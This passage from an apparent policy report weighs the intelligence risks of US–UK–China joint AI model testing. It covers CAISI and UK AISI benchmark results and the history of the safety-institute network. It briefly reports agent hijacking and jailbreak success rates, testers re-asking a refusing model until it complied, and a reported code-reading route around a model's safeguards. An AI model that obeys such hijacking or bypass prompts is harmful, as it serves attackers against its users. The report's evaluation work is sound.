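The host government may not be the only one deciding what to reveal. In most cases a company owns the model, and it may be willing to reveal a weakness that its government would rather hide, or the reverse. Guest and Williams expected that some people at a dialogue would deliberately share information about capabilities because they believed it would build trust. An engineer who works beside a foreign tester for two weeks and comes to like her could do the same.

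## How much a rival would learn that it could not learn otherwise

A host that adds up everything a foreign tester might see will overstate the damage, because the tester's government would have found out some of it anyway. Suppose a state already has a set of other sources, O, such as published reports, customer accounts and spies, and a joint test, J, adds to them. If V is the value of what the state knows, the marginal intelligence value of the test is

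V(J + O) − V(O)

What a rival would learn only from the test is the quantity v − w in the rough formula for when a host should refuse testers. It can be close to zero even when a test reveals a great deal, and it changes as the rival's other sources improve or disappear.

### Testing Chinese models without China's help

Published weights are the best source a rival has outside joint testing. A state that downloads a model can test it as often as it likes from the day the weights come out, and the developer can't block its access.

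The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI, which was housed in the standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first of CAISI's DeepSeek tests, from September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). It also gave AI agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

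The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the method in more detail. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of graduate-level science questions. It committed to its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. Two of them were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their answers.

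| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the set) |
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 100% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the passes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own published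 scores had suggested a lag of about two months.

These tests can be quick. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within 22 days of release. The fastest was a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before it published the weights. The testers must therefore have started with a hosted copy, which is roughly level C access without an agreement. They said the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

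One of these tests used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, whereas the best hacking models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

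UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The institute did not use the Chinese developers' own servers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. They found that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

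The American and British institutes' results agree fairly well. Both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, although the British team found GLM-5.2 weaker on the simulated networks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI, the American institute, estimated a lag of eight months across five fields, while the British estimate of five months covers only short hacking tasks. So a government can estimate how far a rival's open models lag, to within a few months, without asking anyone's permission.

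A rival that downloads a model's weights can study only the version that the developer chose to release. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing hacking-related material from its training data. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, and a similar version without the curbs scored 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified those figures. If they are right, the company has a model that is better at hacking than the one it planned to publish, and the public weights don't show how that model behaves.

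### What Chinese testers can learn about American models

Chinese bodies can do the same with American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but those models are a poor guide to what the best American ones can do. In the table CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking results, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of one set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

The simplest way for a rival to test a closed model is through a paid account, which gives access to the current product on launch day at a trivial cost for a government. UK AISI put the price of one full attempt at its simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. Running its 70 short tasks five times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens an attempt, would use at most 875 million tokens, or about $750 at the same price per token. A Chinese institute with its own equivalent tests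 could therefore measure such a model for less than $2,000.

Answers from a paid account pass through the developer's safeguards, so testing this way measures ordinary ability well but tends to understate dangerous ability. It does show what a criminal with an account could get, which is useful in itself. Some companies also refuse to sell to customers in China.

A tester can get around that refusal by using a reseller or an account registered in a third country, much as the distillation campaigns used false accounts. This adds little delay but makes the results less reliable. A reseller may send the questions to a cheaper model and keep the difference, or the developer may spot the account and close it halfway through the test. Testers can catch crude substitution by comparing their results with published scores, but a small gap could just as easily come from their own settings.

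Official screening would give Beijing another way to examine American models if their developers wanted Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), China requires any developer, foreign or domestic, that offers a model to the Chinese public to submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content rules.

Published test results are free. Developers usually release system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, on launch day. The company chooses which information and benchmarks to include. The gap between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's figure of eight is a reason for caution about relying on such documents, though DeepSeek's figure came from one Chinese company's technical report and American system cards may not have the same problem.

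Safety institutes' reports are more independent, and they describe closed American models too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports UK AISI's announcement that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

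The Kimi K3 assessment was probably more useful to Beijing than either of these reports. To compare Kimi K3 with the best American models, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American ones with system-level safeguards switched off. They published the results but not the transcripts. From those results, Chinese readers can see how far the American models got in the network attack without the defences a customer would meet. This is the kind of level D measurement that the host of a joint test might want to protect.

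### Job changers and spies

Staff who change jobs take knowledge that no report contains, such as which training methods failed and what the company plans to build next. They are reliable about their own work but much less so about the rest of the company. Their knowledge arrives at unpredictable times and starts to go out of date the day they leave, and a government can't send them back to find out how the latest model performed.

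Espionage can produce almost anything, including a model's weights. But an intelligence service can't be sure when a spy will get into a company, whether that person will have access to the right files, or whether the material is genuine. A joint test may provide less than a successful spy would, but it provides a few answers on a date both governments have agreed on.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the method. Suppose that the test result for any model is worth 10 points to a rival that had no other source. Multiply that by the chance that the rival would not learn it anyway:

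- For a model with published weights, the chance is 0, so the marginal value is 0.
- For a closed model on sale, the chance is 0.1, because a determined service can usually buy access, so the marginal value is 1.
- For an unreleased model six months from launch, the chance is 0.7, which leaves room for leaks and spies, so the marginal value is 7.

The value of 7 falls as the launch approaches, because the rival would have a shorter wait for the same information. If the chance falls evenly from 0.7 to 0.1 over the six months, it drops by 0.1 a month.

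| Time until launch | Chance the rival would not learn it anyway | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 | 7 |
| 3 months | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 month | 0.2 | 2 |
| Launch day, on sale but closed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Launch day, weights published | 0 | 0 |

Tests before release tend to come late. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American and British governments helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. On the invented scale, a Chinese tester who joined at that stage would have gained about 2 points. A host can therefore reduce the loss by scheduling the test late, but that leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

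The table doesn't apply to a model the company never plans to sell, or to a version without safeguards, because neither has a launch day when the rival would get access. For these, the figure could stay near 7 until a competitor's model can do the same things.

### Why the marginal value may be larger

Multiplying the value of a test's result by the chance that the rival would not otherwise learn it undervalues confirmation. Suppose an official in Beijing will fund a new defence programme only if he is at least 90% sure that American models can break into a certain kind of system. Rumours and customer accounts make him 60% sure, so he does nothing. If the knowledge is worth 10 points, the multiplication values a joint test at 4, because it treats the rival as already having 60% of the knowledge. But a successful break-in during the test would take the official past 90% and lead him to fund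 the programme, so for this decision the test is worth the full 10 points.

A joint test can also make the other sources more valuable. Suppose a newspaper reports how many chips an American company used to train a model and for how long, and testers then learn how well the model performs. If the rival needed three times as much computing power to reach the same score, it now knows that the American company trains models about three times as efficiently. It could not have learned this from either fact alone. The definition with V(J + O) includes such combinations, but the simple multiplication leaves them out because it values each item separately.

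Early information helps a rival prepare, but some of that preparation is harmless to the host. UK AISI described the months between a closed model's release and an open model of similar ability as a window for defenders. A Chinese hospital that fixes its software in that window does not harm the United States. But the same early information might lead a Chinese hacking unit to exploit software flaws it has kept secret before the American model finds them.

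### When other sources close

The calculation for a closed model on sale assumes that it stays on sale. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, and kept its other models on sale.

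Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 widely with safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It argued that other models on sale could find the same minor flaws without any trick.

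The government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 in a limited way after about two weeks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a letter of 30 June in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company it no longer needed a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the intervening weeks as work to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

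For those 18 days, a rival could not buy an account to measure Fable 5. On the invented scale, the marginal value of a joint test of that model might have risen from 1 to close to 7, then fallen back on 1 July. But an order against all foreign nationals would have stopped Chinese testers too. The wording Anthropic published also covered the British testers who had worked on Fable only weeks earlier.

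The danger for a host therefore comes from a testing agreement that is exempt from such orders. Negotiators might reasonably judge that testing a model already on sale reveals almost nothing, but the agreement could still be in force after the model is no longer sold. The host could prevent this by reviewing the list of covered models whenever commercial access changes.

Chinese sources could also become unavailable. If officials applied Beijing's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools to published model weights, CAISI might lose its best way to measure how well Chinese models can hack. Safety institutes can also stop publishing, as CAISI reportedly has with its research.

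### Open and closed developers

The best American models are mostly closed, and comparable Chinese ones are mostly open, as The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* noted. An exchange is therefore unequal even if each side tests one of the other's leading models. In the worked example, Chinese testers gain 1 point from a closed American model on sale, while American testers gain nothing from an open Chinese model, which they can already download.

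The difference matters more because American models lead. A Chinese tester who questions the best American model also sees roughly what Chinese models may be able to do in some months. An American who questions the best Chinese model mostly sees abilities that American companies already have. This makes Chinese models less valuable to Washington as intelligence, but no less dangerous if criminals use them.

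Washington gets Chinese models free, while Beijing has to bargain for American ones. That is a fair reason for Washington not to swap tests of released models, but a weaker reason to refuse other trades. American testers can't learn from a download how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro or whether the stronger version without the curbs has leaked, and they can't use one to test a model before its release.

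Testing before the weights are published matters most for open-weight models. UK AISI pointed out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, update safeguards or withdraw the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it released the model, and a joint test during those 11 days or shortly before could have changed the decision to publish them. The intelligence loss to China would have been small, since everyone could download the model by the end of the month.

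By this measure, the best candidate for a joint test between the two countries is a Chinese open-weight model shortly before release, and the worst is an American closed model without safeguards, months before release. This ranking does not depend on which government is more trustworthy. Chinese developers might still refuse a joint test, because an American institute that found a serious problem would have a reason to call for a ban on the model.

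### Setting the loss against the safety gained

The safety benefits of a joint test should be judged the same way as the intelligence risks, by counting only what the test adds. For an American model, that means only the dangers that the company, CAISI and the British institute would have missed. If they have already spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards, as Anthropic says they and others did with Fable, a small Chinese team may find little new.

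Joint testing may find something that American testing misses, because models behave differently in different languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. That test was about censorship, but a safeguard that works in English could have similar gaps in Chinese. Beijing is also more likely to believe its own testers than CAISI, and more American testing would not change that.

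In another example with invented numbers, the test takes place a month before launch, so v − w is 2 points. In the worst case, everything the testers see reaches their intelligence services (p = 1). If precautions remove half the exposure (r = 0.5), the earlier formula gives an expected loss of 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 point.

Suppose a serious undetected danger would do the host 100 points of harm, there is a 5% chance the host's own testers have missed one, and the visitors would catch one in five of those. The expected gain from the test is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 point, equal to the expected loss, so the host should be indifferent. If the visitors would catch two in five, the test is worth holding. If the test takes place six months before launch, the loss rises to 3.5 points and the host should refuse, unless the visitors are very good or the extra time to fix problems is worth a lot.

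The sum leaves out trust and what the host learns from the visitors' questions. The result depends on three quantities that governments could measure before inviting anyone.

A government can measure V(O) for its own models. Before CAISI tests an unreleased American model, a separate team could play the rival and estimate the scores using only public reports, paid accounts and press coverage. If the team predicts that the model will solve 60% of the hacking tasks and it solves 62%, a foreign tester would have learned almost nothing from the score. If it solves 85%, the tester would have learned something it could not have worked out from open sources. Repeating the exercise over ten or twenty models would replace the invented 0.7 with a measured value. Because the team would not have the information that spies can add, the exercise would set an upper limit on the marginal value of the scores.

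The second quantity is how many dangers an additional tester finds. The American and British institutes have tested several of the same models, and they could count the flaws that only one of them found. If the second institute rarely finds anything new, a third from a rival state probably won't either, except when testing in its own language. The institutes would need to weight each flaw by severity, because twenty harmless tricks matter less than one that gets a model to help with a pathogen.

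The third is how long the information stays useful. The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap gives a rough limit for hacking scores, because a rival can expect open models of similar ability after that. The gap may be different for biology, and UK AISI warned against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

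## How far spying fears decided who was invited

Governments have had to decide whether to include China in joint AI testing without measuring how much a Chinese tester would learn. Britain faced the choice first, when it held an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The guest list for one session became the membership of the Network, with small changes. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but has had no publicly known part in the testing arrangements that followed. British politicians talked a lot about Chinese spies that autumn, but hardly any of them were referring to spies posing as testers.

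### Bletchley Park, November 2023

That September, the Financial Times reported that early descriptions of the summit had only "like-minded countries" attending. By then James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, were defending a decision to invite China as well. Dowden said ministers were still "working through" what part China would play.

A week before Cleverly confirmed China's invitation, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*. The man denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. LBC's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* reported that some Conservative MPs, including former party leader Iain Duncan Smith, had warned of a possible Chinese "espionage cell" in Westminster.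 Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

A week before the summit, former prime minister Liz Truss renewed the dispute by asking her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that nobody could expect it to keep promises made at a summit. She also thought Britain's decision to strip Huawei equipment from its 5G networks should have guided the invitations. Sunak said in a speech the same day that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

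Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher stance on Beijing, came closest to expressing the worry about testers. He told Forrest and Devlin that China might find out "what everyone is up to" and then go its own way, though he thought the invitation was broadly good news. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said he wanted China in the talks on safety because separate Chinese and Western methods of ensuring safety "would not be safe". But he said new AI technology was something Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies".

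The summit roughly followed that line. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended the opening, and China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. The governments planned to work on outside tests with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They would share results with countries where a model was due to be used, but only if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

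Reporters asked Sunak why he had not invited China to the testing talks. According to Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, he defended having China at part of the summit and said Britain's policy was to work with Beijing where it could while guarding against risks, which he did not specify.

A day later, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), Wu's ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, although he was missing from Britain's list and from the group photograph. Forrest and Devlin had written that the second day would have a small group under Sunak and separate ministerial meetings under the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. Wu may have sat with Donelan's ministers while Sunak's group dealt with testing, but neither government confirmed this. Reuters added that China did not back the testing agreement and that the ministry would not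 say why. The public evidence does not show whether Britain kept China out or China declined to join.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

American and Chinese officials met for their Geneva talks a week before the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. The Americans complained of China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese complained of "restrictions and pressure", according to the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024).

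On 21 May 2024, the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They referred back to that session and announced an ambition to build a network "among key partners". They listed "the promotion of appropriate research security practices" as a possible joint activity. Research security usually means protecting research from theft or misuse. The network's founding document comes no closer than this to mentioning espionage, and it doesn't mention China.

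The organisers of the AI Seoul Summit reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting on 22 May, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not one of them.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) named the Network's ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was new, and Germany and Italy now took part only through the EU. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners".

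She left some room for Chinese guests. ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* quotes her as saying that her department was "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists". She thought every country should agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. The department also planned to invite experts from universities, industry and civil society to parts of the meeting, so a Chinese professor could have attended without China's government becoming a member.

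It is not clear that spying fears decided who was invited. TIME, which covered the San Francisco meeting on 20 November, named no Chinese guests and called China's absence from the Network notable. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". That same day the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1, so the Network was launching without a country close to the frontier of AI.

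| Date | Agreement | Participants | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| 2 November 2023 | Plan to test new models together | 10 countries and the EU | Not on the list |
| 21 May 2024 | Statement of intent to form a network | The same 10 and the EU | Not on the list |
| 22 May 2024 | Ministerial statement on AI safety | 27 countries and the EU | Invited to the meeting, did not sign |
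| 21 November 2024 | Launch of the Network | 9 countries and the EU | Not a member |

### The Network after its launch

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said that its members might run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, "as appropriate". Before the San Francisco meeting, testers from three members, the United States, Britain and Singapore, had already led a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. Chinese testers could already download the model, so taking part would not have given them any new access to it. They would have learned how the three institutes set up their tests and how much their results differed, which is level A or B information.

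The Network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A February 2026 update to Werner (2024), *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit*, described the change as an expansion as well as a rebranding. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the expansion reached China or that any Chinese body has joined the Network's tests. The new name drops both "safety" and "institutes", so a Chinese organisation would no longer have to call itself a safety institute to fit in, though that was probably never the main obstacle.

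### Why China was not in the room

The Network's membership nearly matches the list of governments in Sunak's testing session in November 2023, so an explanation for China's absence has to apply to that date. The accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale came later. They can help explain why members have not admitted China since, but not why it was absent at the start.

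China's lack of an official safety institute explains little about why it was not invited. When the eleven participants met at Bletchley, only Britain and the United States had announced institutes. The Commerce Department later accepted an "equivalent government-backed scientific office" in place of an institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were coming, which means these countries joined before they had institutes. China had government bodies that tested models, such as CAICT. At most, the lack of an obvious counterpart made it easier to leave China out.

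Alliances fit the membership list much better than spying fears do. Officials described the members as like-minded, as key partners and as allies, and most of them have defence treaties with the United States. Washington had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally three months before announcing that Kenya would be a member. India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, but none was a founding member of the Network. Fear of Chinese testers cannot explain India's absence, but a preference for a small group of close partners could, as could India's own priorities.

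"Like-minded" is a vague term, and a government might not apply it to a country whose spies it distrusts. But critics' objections were more often about values. Truss mainly charged that Beijing used technology for oppression, and Schumer was concerned about who would write the rules. Both objections would apply even if every Chinese tester were honest.

Spying mattered most in British domestic politics, where it clearly made inviting Chinese officials riskier for the government. The researcher's arrest had nothing to do with AI, but it made any Chinese official at a British event a target for backbenchers. In the United States the evidence is thinner. The San Francisco meeting was two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The day before it opened, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level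 AI. A Chinese delegation would have been an easy target there too, but no official gave that as a reason for not inviting one.

What officials and legislators said about espionage is scattered and mostly indirect:

| Speaker | Concern | Bearing on testers who spy |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Smith | A spy cell in Westminster | None; it was about Parliament |
| Truss | Huawei, state control, broken promises | Weak; Huawei was a worry about equipment |
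| Seely | China would see what others were doing | Direct, but he backed the invitation |
| Camrose | New technology is for allies only | Fairly close; he spoke of sharing, not theft |
| Sunak | Protecting against unnamed risks | Unclear |
| US officials in Geneva | China's misuse of AI | None; it was about how China uses AI |

None of them said publicly that Chinese testers might steal a model, copy it or use a test to measure it. The government of the day might have had these fears without voicing them. A minister who has just welcomed a Chinese delegation has good reason not to call its members possible spies, and a British spokesperson refused to discuss the participation of individual countries. Any advice the security services gave ministers is not public.

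The strongest evidence for the espionage explanation is that Britain let China into the general discussion of risks but kept it out, at least officially, when the subject became access to unreleased models. A government worried about spies would do this, but so would one that wanted a quick agreement among friends, which is the reason Dowden gave. On the eve of the testing session he told Bloomberg TV that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions where like-minded countries worked together.

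The Network is a better test of the two explanations because most of its planned work was far less sensitive than testing unreleased models. Members planned to compare methods, agree on how to interpret tests and share results when they saw fit. If fear of testers had been the deciding factor, China would probably have been offered some role in this less sensitive work. Raimondo's remark about scientists suggests that Washington considered an opening, but no formal one followed. The record therefore supports choice among allies as the main explanation, with British domestic politics limiting how much Sunak could offer. Spying fears look like a contributing cause, more visible in how politically damaging it was to invite China than in any judgement about what testers might take. This reading deserves moderate confidence at best because it rests on public statements.

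### Options between admission and exclusion

A few weeks before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three kinds of membership and pointed out that other international bodies, such as the World Trade Organization, already work this way.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with a safety institute or equivalent | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources |
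| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Working groups and some shared resources, but no vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities, companies and individual experts | Particular working groups or projects |

They thought associate membership could also suit a country that does serious safety work but that core members hesitate to work with because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. They suggested that China could join on those terms, much as Britain had invited it to some of the Bletchley meetings. If members did not want the Chinese government at all, they could admit particular people or institutions as observers. The suggested candidates included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, which they noted has closer ties to the state than the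 others.

They also favoured trying out such partners in temporary groups, each with a single task such as writing one kind of test. If the partnership went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and the members would know more when they next had to decide whom to invite.

This would keep the intelligence risk low, since none of the three tiers includes a right to query another member's models. An observer who helps to define an AI incident learns what the other members count as one, and perhaps which ones they have seen. An observer could still hear useful remarks in informal conversation. The Americans and British might also speak less frankly with a Chinese colleague in the room, which would be a loss to the other members even if nobody spied.

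Tiers help less with political objections. Forrest and Devlin reported before the Bletchley summit that Britain planned to leave Chinese officials out of the second day, but Truss still demanded that Sunak cancel the invitation. A politician who objects on principle to Chinese officials attending is unlikely to be satisfied by making them observers. Beijing may also dislike observer status. Adan and colleagues acknowledged that formal categories could disappoint countries given a lower status than they expected.

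Their most cautious advice concerned the Network's existing members. Several companies already gave the American and British institutes early access to models, and a natural next step was to extend that access to the whole Network. More institutes could then test, and companies would deal with one set of procedures. Adan and colleagues advised against it for the time being. They gave four reasons:

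- The information is too sensitive to spread widely, perhaps even among core members, since technical details could help others build dangerous systems.
- It could reach rivals, or members with weaker cybersecurity than the American and British institutes have.
- Companies probably want to choose for themselves whom they let in, especially as some members, such as the EU's AI Office, can regulate them.
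- The Network cannot put pressure on companies. Firms cooperate with Washington and London partly because they are based there.

Similar caution applied to testing methods, because the best ways to test for national security risks might be suitable to share only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. Of the ten founding members, four (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. On that view, Japan and France would not see all the methods, and Kenya would see fewer than they would.

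Even if the Network had admitted China in 2024, membership would not have let Chinese testers question an unreleased OpenAI model. Level D access came from agreements that were each between one company and one government. Much of the argument about admitting China therefore concerned access that the Network did not give any of its members.

### Testing behind closed doors at home

Inside the United States, the same concern for secrecy has pushed testing towards the security agencies. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the American institute announced that it would chair a taskforce called TRAINS, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. TIME reported that its subjects included nuclear and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The institute was also the Network's first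 chair. A Chinese scientist who accepted an invitation would have been the guest of an office organising weapons-related AI tests with the Pentagon, and Beijing would have had reason to dislike that.

CAISI, which replaced the institute, now has agreements with five American developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards. Under the new agreements, CAISI can also test in classified environments, which are rooms and computers restricted to people with a security clearance.

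A classified setting solves several problems that make joint tests hard. The testers can ask about nuclear weapon design, because everyone who sees the question may lawfully know the answer. The developer's model and the government's answer key both stay in the room. If the model finds a new flaw in widely used software, the government at least knows who has learned of it.

Classified testing also makes it harder to cooperate with other countries. An allied tester needs a clearance that Washington recognises, which a Chinese tester has no chance of getting. The results and methods may be classified too. When Bessent speaks of exchanging best practices with China, American officials can offer what CAISI has learned in its open work, but the tests for the gravest dangers are the most likely to have become classified.

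CAISI's mandate makes it an odd partner for Chinese officials. The centre compares American and adversary systems, and the Commerce Department has ordered it to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

### China's account and its alternatives

Chinese state media blamed British politics for the partial invitation. When reports appeared in September 2023 that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit, the Global Times called the affair part of a self-staged "China spies" farce and quoted experts who said the government was giving in to hawks in Parliament. Much of this matches the British record, though the newspaper did not consider whether any of the security worries were reasonable.

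Chinese officials were more restrained in public. At Bletchley, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation called for international cooperation and a larger say for developing countries in AI governance. When asked about Wu's second day, the ministry referred reporters to the British. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley's contribution to international AI governance. Beijing seems to have decided that signing the declaration mattered more than complaining about who was invited.

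The call to give developing countries a larger say has shaped what China has backed since. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Both could include many more countries than the Network, and they focus more on development and access to AI than on testing dangerous models. China cannot be left out of either, but they do little to get testers from rival countries to test the same system.

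CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, is closer to the Network's work. After its launch, nobody could argue that foreigners had no one to invite, although it had no testers of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as a possible route to cooperation on catastrophic risks and a way for outsiders to learn how China's approach to governing frontier AI was changing. A wary official in Beijing could see giving outsiders that insight as a risk.

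## How arms inspectors were admitted while secrets were kept

Limiting a rival's weapons requires the rival's participation, whereas governments could launch the Network without China. Arms negotiators therefore had to find ways to let a rival's experts into a site without showing them everything there. The resulting inspection rules, called managed access, let inspectors check an agreed fact while other secrets stay covered. The record of these rules is the best historical evidence on premise 4, the claim that no arrangement would cut the exposure enough and still leave a useful test.

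Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member that suspects another of hiding weapons can ask for an inspection at short notice. To protect its secrets, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. In the convention's first 25 years in force, no member asked for such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rules would work against a host that was hiding weapons.

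### The Joint Verification Experiment

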